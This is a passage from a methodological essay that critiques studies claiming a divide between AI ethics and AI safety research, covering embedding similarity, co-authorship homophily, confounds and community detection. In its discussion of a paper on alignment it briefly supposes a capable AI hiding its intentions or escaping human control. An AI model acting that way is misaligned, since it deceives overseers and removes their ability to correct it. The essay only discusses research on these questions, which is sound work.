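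They don't state the yearly values in the text, and a cosine similarity means little without a scale. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.109 between random pairs of different abstracts, measured with a small embedding model. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.82 between papers in the same field and year, measured with a different model. A rise of 0.05 would be nearly half of the first figure and a sixteenth of the second. To judge the rise between ethics and safety, readers would need to know how much similarity changed between other pairs of fields under the same model.

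### How similarity can rise without exchange

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, one each for how much a paper is about language models, fairness and control. At first, ethics papers are only about fairness and safety papers are only about control. Then researchers in both fields start writing about language models.

| | Ethics | Safety | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
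| After | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

After the change, only the number for language models is above zero in both lists. The dot product is therefore 1, each list has a length of √2, and the similarity is 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.5. Ethics papers still don't discuss control, and safety papers don't discuss fairness.

Something like this may have happened in medicine. Filimonovic and colleagues measured how closely scientific papers from non-English-speaking countries resembled American papers from the same field and year. In the life sciences, the similarity held steady through 2022 and fell in 2023, while it rose in other fields. They suggest that COVID-19 research had temporarily given researchers the same subject. When they excluded medicine, similarity rose in the life sciences too.

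If two fields can become less similar again when researchers lose interest in a shared subject, the rise in similarity between ethics and safety might last only as long as both fields write about chatbots.

### Which field moved

The finding that safety is moving towards ethics depends on the averages used as targets, which combine papers from all years. If most of a field's papers are recent, its average already reflects the new subject, so the other field's recent papers will seem to be moving towards it.

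Suppose both fields move exactly as in the table, but three quarters of the ethics papers and only one quarter of the safety papers date from after the change. With every embedding scaled to length 1, the similarity of safety papers to the ethics average rises from 0 to 0.40, while that of ethics papers to the safety average rises from 0 to 0.13. Safety appears to have moved three times as far as ethics, although both moved the same distance.

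It isn't clear how much this affects the real figures, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't report how many of their papers come from each year. Silva and Oduro's counts for FAccT and AIES imply that more than half of the ethics corpus dates from 2023 or later. The safety corpus goes back at least to a 2011 paper on robot learning, but it may also contain many recent papers from AI companies.

A change in sources could have had a similar effect. The ethics papers come from the same two conferences throughout, but some of the safety papers came from a database search that ended in November 2023. Later safety papers come only from the chosen organisations and researchers. If they write more about chatbots and human values than the engineers whose work the search found, safety research would seem to move towards ethics even if no researcher had changed subject.

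Researchers could easily fix both problems by comparing each year's papers with the other field's average for a fixed early period, such as 2018 to 2020, and by limiting the safety papers to sources that cover every year.

### More uniform fields and more uniform prose

The average over all pairs has another weakness. If every embedding has length 1, this average equals the dot product of the two fields' average embeddings, *e* for ethics and *s* for safety:

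average similarity = *e* · *s* = |*e*| |*s*| cos(*e*, *s*)

The cosine on the right measures how close the two fields are in overall direction. The lengths |*e*| and |*s*| measure how uniform each field is. If all ethics papers were identical, |*e*| would be 1, and it shrinks as they become more varied. So the average can rise because each field has become more uniform, even if the two are no closer in direction.

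Dividing by the similarity within each field removes this effect:

cos(*e*, *s*) = similarity between fields / √(similarity within ethics × similarity within safety)

Suppose similarity within each field rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and similarity between them rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The raw between-field similarity has grown by a third, but the corrected figure, its ratio to within-field similarity, is 0.5 in both years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could calculate this ratio from their existing embeddings.

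The correction wouldn't remove the effect of AI writing tools. If a chatbot gives every abstract the same tone, papers in the two fields become more alike, and the corrected figure rises too. Several studies have tried to measure how strongly these tools affect similarity.

Filimonovic and colleagues studied 5.65 million papers published from 2021 to 2024. They classed a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained any of a set of telltale words, such as "delve", whose use in its field had at least quadrupled over those years. After the release of ChatGPT, the AI-assisted papers moved closer to American scientific English than the others did, especially when their authors came from countries whose languages are very different from English. The researchers checked this by repeating the comparison with only American papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The finding supports Gyevnár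 and Kasirzadeh's warning, but only about 6 percent of the observations counted as AI-assisted. The comparison was also always within a field, so it doesn't show how much the tools raise similarity between fields.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, looked for passages that resemble earlier work. They took about 26,000 full papers from eight subjects, including machine learning and medicine, and compared each with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. Keeping that number fixed prevents a growing literature from creating more chances of a match. They also required that matching passages share no author and no run of five words, so the matches are not copied text.

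| | 2015–2020 average | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of text that resembles recent work | 0.43% | 1.34% |
| Pairs of passages that express the same idea, per year | 26 | 139 |

The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel think AI writing tools probably contributed but say their study doesn't establish the cause.

Their citation data are more relevant to ethics and safety. The number of matched pairs of papers grew from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but the number in which one paper cited the other grew only from 27 to 36. Texts can therefore become more alike with little visible increase in exchange between their authors.

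The study is weaker evidence about average similarity, because the matches are rare and extremely close, and a small rise in them would hardly change an average over all pairs of papers. In bioinformatics, Doron-Arad and Mossel also compared randomly chosen passages from different papers, and the share that were nearly identical in meaning stayed low and roughly stable.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) divides computer science abstracts into two halves by how closely each resembles the abstract most like it. By September 2024, language models had modified an estimated 23.0 percent of sentences in the more similar half and 18.7 percent in the less similar half. Language models may make abstracts more alike, but researchers in crowded subjects may also use them more. If language-model research is such a subject, some of the similarity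 that comes from a shared topic would look like an effect of AI writing.

### What changed inside each field

Silva and Oduro's classification shows more clearly what safety researchers moved towards. In 2020, 56 percent of safety papers were about interpretability and other ways to understand models. By 2025, the share had fallen to about a third. Over the same period, the combined share for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 percent. Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models as companies released chatbots.

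The 2020 figure is unreliable because there were only 34 safety papers that year, and 18 percent of them is about six. The 2025 figures are much more reliable. Safety researchers also didn't abandon interpretability, as the number of papers on it kept growing, from about 19 to about 417.

Ethics research changed less, with fairness staying near 40 percent of papers and privacy near 22 percent. This agrees with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that most of the change was in safety research, but it suggests a different reason. Safety abstracts may now resemble ethics abstracts because they discuss chatbots, users and harmful answers instead of robots and image classifiers.

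If safety researchers were also taking up the concerns of ethics, their abstracts would probably mention harm to people more often. The share that did was 10.6 percent in 2020–2022 and 11.3 percent in 2023–2025. Silva and Oduro emphasise that this share barely changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold.

The figures imply that the early share is based on about 17 of 160 papers. Its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 7 to 16 percent, so the true share could have risen or fallen by several points. The data do rule out a large increase, such as a doubling from 5.5 to 11 percent.

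The share should probably have risen even without new interest in ethics, because interpretability papers became a smaller part of the total. Only 2 percent of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, compared with about 16 percent of other safety abstracts. If both rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall figure from about 8 percent in 2020 to about 11 percent in 2025. Since the figure stayed nearly flat, it could have fallen slightly within individual topics, though 17 papers are too few to be sure.

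Research on race offers a more direct test of whether a shared object brings shared ideas. Silva and Oduro count about 79 race-focused papers on language models or other generative systems, up from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025. That is more than half of the race-focused papers of 2025, so this part of ethics has taken up the systems that safety researchers study. (The count comes from a keyword search and is approximate.)

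| Race-focused papers | Total | Harm described only in ethics terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On generative systems | 79 | 76 (96%) |
| On other systems | 175 | 169 (97%) |

The second row is the totals minus the papers on generative AI. Researchers who study racial harm use safety vocabulary just as rarely when writing about chatbots as when writing about face recognition. This is a demanding test, because racial harm is hard to describe in other terms, but at least in this area, language models haven't changed the vocabulary.

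There are some signs that ideas are moving between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to recent ethics papers on preventing jailbreaking and to mathematical work on explaining a model's internal parts. Safety researchers developed most of the methods for explaining those parts, so these ethics papers are better evidence of borrowing than a general rise in similarity would be. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give them as examples and don't count them by year. They also note that ethics researchers haven't widely adopted some of the main techniques, such as tracing the circuits inside a model.

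Researchers who use the same term may not mean the same thing by it. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper about the meanings of "AI alignment", distinguishes three goals that researchers pursue under that name: making a system reliably do what its developers want, keeping it from creating or worsening harmful social trends, and preventing a highly capable system from pursuing its own goals and escaping human control.

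They argue that these goals can conflict. Suppose a team finds a way to stop a chatbot from making things up. Someone worried about misinformation would welcome this, but someone worried about an AI takeover might object unless other protections came with it, because a model that better understands its situation could also be better at hiding its intentions. They would disagree about whether the result was progress, even though they were studying the same system and using the same word.

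Jha and colleagues recommend separate conferences and reviewer pools for the different ideals, while Roytburg and Miller want reviewers from both fields to work together. So even people who agree that the fields now study the same thing can disagree about whether they should share institutions.

### Separating a shared object from exchange

A better study would begin by labelling the system each paper is about separately from the concern that motivates it. Let *p* be the share of ethics papers about language models and *q* the same share for safety. If one draws a paper at random from each field, both are about language models with probability *p* × *q*. The average similarity between the fields is then

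*pqA* + (1 − *pq*)*B*

where *A* is the average similarity of pairs in which both papers are about language models and *B* is the average for all other pairs. In this invented example, *A* is 0.30 and *B* is 0.10 in both periods:

| | *p* | *q* | Pairs about language models | Average similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.104 |
| Late | 50% | 80% | 40% | 0.180 |

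The average rises by nearly three quarters, even though ethics and safety papers about the same systems are no more alike than before. If the fields were also starting to share ideas, *A* itself should rise.

AI writing could raise *A* too, so the study would need a control group. Papers that use language models for translation would work well, because their authors have the same writing tools but need not care about fairness or control. If ethics papers became more similar to safety papers than to translation papers over time, neither the shared object nor a general change in style would explain it. Researchers could also repeat the comparison on abstracts probably written without AI. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) describes 48 classifiers trained to detect AI-assisted abstracts and tested on more than 620,000 preprints.

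None of this would establish that researchers in the two fields use each other's work, which requires citation data. For each ethics paper about language models, researchers could find ten earlier papers from each field that resemble it equally closely, and then check which ones it cites. Suppose it cites four of the ethics papers and one of the safety papers. The ratio of safety to ethics citations would then be one to four. If language models were bringing the fields together, that ratio should move towards one over the years.

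The same approach would work for co-authorship, provided the study labelled people by what they had published before each period. Otherwise a joint paper would help to determine its authors' labels, as it does in Roytburg and Miller's network. Researchers could then compare ethicists who began to study language models after 2022 with ethicists who kept studying other systems. If the first group started to write with safety researchers or cite them more often, and the second didn't, that would be good evidence that studying the same systems contributed to the change. It wouldn't be conclusive, because ethicists who already had friends in AI safety may have been more likely to switch to language models.

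Much of the necessary data already exists. Roytburg and Miller have author lists and years for all the papers they studied, so they could compare 2020–2022 with 2023–2025 now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to label whether each paper refers to the other field, so they would only need to sort those labels by year.

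## Missing comparisons and other explanations for the gap

Any two research subjects are somewhat separate, because people who write repeatedly about one subject tend to find their co-authors there. To show that the gap between ethics and safety is unusual, a study would need to measure another pair of neighbouring fields, such as privacy and fairness, in the same way. None of the three main studies does this. A homophily of 83.1 percent could be far above chance and still be normal for neighbouring fields.

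### The nearest published figures

The closest comparison comes from research on AI in education. In *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, Feng and Kirkley (2020) studied 2,022 authors who published in three journals and conference proceedings from 2010 to 2019. They defined each author's primary discipline as the one in which that author had published most, and found that 81 percent of co-author pairs had the same primary discipline.

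In AI in education, 81 percent of coauthor pairs shared a primary discipline, which is almost as high as 83.1 percent. But 75 percent of the pairs who had never written together also did, because most of the authors were computer scientists. Using 75 percent as the chance level gives an assortativity coefficient of roughly (0.81 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.24. Roytburg and Miller's percentages imply coefficients of 0.66 for authors and 0.40 for papers, so ethics and safety look more divided than the disciplines within AI in education.

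The comparison is rough. Feng and Kirkley based each author's label on their whole publication record, so a single joint paper hardly affects it, while in Roytburg and Miller's author network one joint paper can decide the label. The authors Feng and Kirkley studied also all published in venues devoted to one interdisciplinary subject, where people from different disciplines have a reason to meet.

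Their other main finding, which may be more useful, is that researchers had usually published in several disciplines but tended to write with people whose backgrounds resembled their own. Similarly, half of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network have used the vocabulary of both fields, but most ties stay within one. This combination may be common in interdisciplinary research rather than peculiar to AI ethics and safety.

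Citation studies provide some background but no figure comparable to these, because Frank and colleagues compared AI with whole disciplines. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, a summary of that work, Frank reports that social scientists are less likely to cite AI research written in industry. A project page on the same study, *evolution of AI*, adds that AI research relies less than it once did on psychology and cognitive science. Weak exchange between ethics and safety could therefore be one case of a wider gap between social science and AI engineering.

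Researchers could build better reference pairs from data they already have. Roytburg and Miller's keyword list has separate headings for privacy and fairness in its ethics half, and for interpretability and safety evaluations/red-teaming in its safety half. These four topics form six pairs, two within a field and four across the fields. If the four cross-field pairs were no further apart than the other two, the boundary between ethics and safety would add no separation beyond that of ordinary specialisation. Researchers should choose the pairs before seeing the results, because a carefully picked pair could make almost any gap look large or small.

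### A gap produced by method alone

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements underlie the gap. Critics of AI safety argue that it distracts from present harms by drawing money, talent and attention towards unlikely catastrophes. Critics of AI ethics argue that its recommendations, such as calls for justice, are often too vague for engineers to implement. Roytburg and Miller don't test whether either disagreement affects who writes with whom.

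A difference in methods could produce the same gap without any disagreement. Suppose 200 researchers all choose co-authors who use the same method they do, regardless of whether those co-authors work on ethics or safety.

| | Ethics researchers | Safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social scientists | 90 | 10 |
| Engineers | 10 | 90 |

A tie between two engineers joins two safety researchers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and two ethics researchers with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Homophily among engineers is therefore 82 percent, and by the same calculation it is 82 percent among social scientists. Chance in the whole network is 50 percent, so the assortativity coefficient is 0.64. This is almost exactly what Roytburg and Miller's figures imply for real authors, although nobody in the example cares which field a co-author belongs to. (A null model that shuffles labels across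 the whole network would report a highly significant divide.)

The real fields don't differ this much in method, at least by coarse measures. Silva and Oduro found automated metrics in 93.8 percent of safety papers and 68.5 percent of ethics papers, so most ethics research at these conferences is computational too. The next table shows the same calculation with their percentages, counting each paper as one person and assuming that the fields are equally large, that everyone has the same number of ties, and that all work on model internals also uses automated metrics.

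| How researchers divide by method | Homophily if only method matters |
| --- | --- |
| Invented example above | 82% |
| Automated metrics, or none | 55% |
| Model internals, other automated metrics, or neither | 62% |

Differences this coarse could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. Finer categories of method would explain more, but adjusting for them would also remove some of the separation researchers are trying to measure. For example, nearly everyone who traces the circuits inside a language model counts as a safety researcher, so "circuit analysis" is almost a safety topic as well as a method.

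AI ethics and AI safety are both interdisciplinary, but they draw on different disciplines in different proportions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension between the fields comes from the standards of evidence they inherited from those disciplines more than from disagreement about values. They leave the question to anthropologists.

### Employers and countries

People also write papers with their colleagues. If one company employs many safety researchers and one institute employs many ethicists, co-authorship within each workplace will raise homophily even if everyone is happy to work across the fields. Roytburg and Miller say that separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments, which they call "institutional geography", sustain the divide. But they report no data on funders or departments, so this is a hypothesis about their network rather than a finding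 from it.

A little evidence counts against the broadest version of this explanation. The doctoral students who mapped AI safety found that researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits write papers with one another almost as often as chance would predict. But that result covers only safety, and it concerns types of institution, so it doesn't rule out separation between individual institutions of the same type, such as two universities.

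Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap comes from geography. *Meet me in the middle* (2017), a study of German research, shows one way to do it. It divides the country into small regions and compares the number of co-authorships between regions with the number expected. It finds that regions tend to collaborate with others that have similar research output. The same calculation for ethics and safety would compare the number of co-authorships between, say, Californian safety researchers and British ethicists with the number expected from how often Californian and British AI researchers write together in general.

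Several of these explanations could be true at once. Separate coefficients for each characteristic, like those in *Collaboration in sensor network research*, can't show how much each one contributes when the characteristics overlap. If most engineers in a network also work for companies in the same city, then profession, type of employer and city will all appear to matter.

### Comparing similar authors

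Matching could separate the effect of field from these other influences. Researchers would take pairs of people who co-wrote a paper at, for example, NeurIPS in 2024. They would match each pair with two people who published there in the same year and used the same methods, but had never written together. They would then compare how often the two kinds of pair share a field. Feng and Kirkley compare co-authors with non-co-authors in this way, but without matching.

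In the invented example, 82 percent of the pairs of engineers who have written together share a field, and so do 82 percent of the pairs who haven't. The field effect correctly disappears when only engineers are compared. If 95 percent of the co-author pairs had shared a field, method couldn't have explained the remaining 13 percentage points of homophily.

The same comparison can be written as a formula. Researchers sort ties into cells, each with one method, one venue and one year, and leave out ties that join people in different cells. If *w*ₖ is the share of the remaining ties in cell *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share of tie ends in that cell that belong to safety researchers, then

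expected homophily = Σ *w*ₖ [*p*ₖ² + (1 − *p*ₖ)²]

This number would replace the chance level of about 50 percent. Researchers could add employer and country in the same way, using the affiliations in OpenAlex, one of Roytburg and Miller's sources of abstracts.

Many cells would be nearly empty. For example, dividing the 63 safety papers at the ethics conferences by venue, year and method would leave only one or two per cell. Most of the usable comparisons would come from the large machine learning and language processing conferences.

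Matching by venue also changes the question. If ethicists go to FAccT because they feel unwelcome at NeurIPS, their choice of conference is part of the separation, and a comparison within each conference hides it. The unadjusted figure measures how far apart the fields are, and the matched one estimates how much of that distance remains among people with similar skills who already attend the same events, so both are worth reporting.

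### Two groups, or many

All these comparisons assume there are two groups, as the three main studies do. A study that starts with two labels can measure how far apart the labelled groups are, but it can't show whether there are more than two.

Community detection algorithms start with only the ties between authors and look for groups with many ties inside them and few between them. Many try to maximise modularity, which is the share of ties inside groups minus the share expected by chance. One common approach starts with each author in a separate group, then keeps merging groups as long as modularity rises. Researchers then check whether the resulting groups match their labels.

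Suppose there are ten research teams of equal size, five studying ethics and five studying safety, and no team coauthors papers with another. The ethics teams are as isolated from each other as they are from the safety teams, but homophily is 100 percent, which looks like a complete split between two fields. Dividing the authors by field gives a modularity of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while dividing them by team gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the algorithm would return ten groups.

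Roytburg and Miller's percentages imply a modularity of 0.831 − 0.506 = 0.325 for their two fields. An algorithm would almost certainly find a division with a higher score, because co-authorship networks are full of tight teams. A more useful test is to see how those teams merge into larger groups. The two-field picture gains support if ethics teams mostly join other ethics teams, but loses support if fairness engineers join robustness engineers before joining legal scholars.

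Community detection algorithms can find apparent communities in random networks, and the algorithms' settings affect how many they find. Researchers would need to repeat these tests with several settings and report which groups persist.

The existing studies come close to this but don't do it. Roytburg and Miller cite Newman and Girvan's 2004 paper on finding communities in networks as a guide to best practice, but apply their own labels. Their map of papers grouped by similarity of meaning uses a method that returns as many groups as the user requests, in this case ten. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh let an algorithm group papers by topic, but used the result to draw up their lists of risks and remedies, not to test whether there are two fields.

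Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) reject the two-camp picture in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes, the first concerned with present social harms and the second with extinction. In their view, the two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave many people out. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous and how much control individuals should have over AI systems. Positions on these questions may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. Security professionals, open-source developers and people who want faster AI progress form further groups, and political and demographic identities cut across all of them.

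Bristow and colleagues accept that the two sides differ. They think one of the main disagreements is over how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and that this drives later disputes about urgency and money. They also think the sides have different values, with one inclined to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other to put disadvantaged people first.

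Bristow and colleagues' argument is persuasive about opinions, but it doesn't settle how people collaborate. Researchers could hold many different combinations of views and still write papers in two separate clusters, and people who disagree about extinction could work together on privacy. Much of the evidence for the stereotypes comes from press articles, blogs and social media, where the loudest disagreements may not represent ordinary researchers.

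*Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) describes an ethics debate whose extremes are faith that better technology will fix society and scepticism that emphasises AI's unacceptable risks. Sorting authors between these extremes, instead of into ethics and safety, might put a fairness engineer and an alignment engineer together.

Roytburg and Miller call the gap a "schism" throughout. A commentary excerpted by the technology site OODA Loop objects that the word implies a whole that later broke apart, and that ethics and safety never formed one. Roytburg and Miller's own history gives the fields different origins, and their pooled network can't show a break. If the fields started apart, the gap could even have narrowed over time.

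### What fieldwork adds

Interviews and observation can show why people work together, which author lists don't record. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the culture of AI safety in a 2023 working paper and a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. According to Silva and Oduro, the working paper describes an "epistemic community", a group of people united by how they produce knowledge. Its members share methods and a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, and their funding sources overlap. The community grew up mainly outside universities and is dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and texts.

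This supports an explanation based on institutions and culture. People who enter a field through the same networks and apply to the same funders will often write together, whatever they think of AI ethics. It also suggests that an author survey should ask, for example, how co-authors met and who paid for their work.

But the description, like the survey of Alignment Forum users, may not fit everyone whom a classifier labels as a safety researcher. Like the 83.1 percent figure, the term "insular" also needs a comparison, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that equivalent research on AI ethics is largely lacking. Fieldworkers might find that ethicists have their own shared texts, funders and routes into the field. Comparable interviews in both fields would help show whether the safety community is unusually closed or both are ordinary academic communities.

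### Whether separation is a problem

All three main studies take a side on what should happen next. Roytburg and Miller set out to argue that integrating the fields is necessary and feasible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh look for empirical support for bridging the fields, but limit their case to shared research problems and leave open whether the communities or their worldviews should come together. Silva and Oduro want AI research to confront anti-Blackness and aim to establish whether AI safety does so.

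These aims make it more important to know what result would have counted against each argument, though they don't make the figures wrong. Silva and Oduro name such results; for instance, their first expectation would have failed if race-focused research had risen at the mainstream conferences alongside safety research. Roytburg and Miller use statistical tests, but don't say how small a gap would have persuaded them that the fields were adequately connected.

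People who see separation as a barrier worry about politics as well as research. Bristow and colleagues compare the separation to disputes over climate change and COVID-19, in which division weakened the collective response. They fear two hostile camps would lead to deadlock over regulation. Roytburg and Miller argue that each field already gives policymakers an incomplete picture. They contrast the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which in their view neglects bias and fairness, with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which doesn't address long-term catastrophe. This contrast is weak evidence, because documents with different remits would differ even if their authors worked together.

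Better evidence comes from cases in which one field's remedy causes a harm that the other field studies. For example, toxicity filters can harm speakers of African American English, and safety engineers might have noticed this before release if they had worked with dialect specialists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that isolated fields may reinvent each other's concepts.

A shared institution can probably help people meet. *Collaboration in sensor network research* describes a research centre that brought together engineers, biologists, seismologists and others from five Californian universities. The largest connected group in the centre's network contained 18 of 35 authors in 2001 and 280 of 291 by 2007. Some of this growth was automatic, because each year's network also included all earlier papers. There was also no comparison with a similar group that lacked a centre.

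Others see the gap as a division of labour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a forced synthesis might weaken, and that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values. Another advantage of independence is that if ethicists and safety researchers separately conclude that a benchmark is invalid, their agreement is stronger evidence than a joint paper by people who have already persuaded each other.

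The two views are partly compatible. Bristow and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, institutions that give different concerns to different teams. This would keep specialists apart for much of their work while making one organisation responsible for both fields. The main disagreement is over how often important problems are missed because the teams work separately. Researchers could investigate this by collecting known cases in which a safeguard harmed a particular group, then checking who discovered the harm, how long it took, and whether mixed teams found such problems sooner than similar teams from one field.
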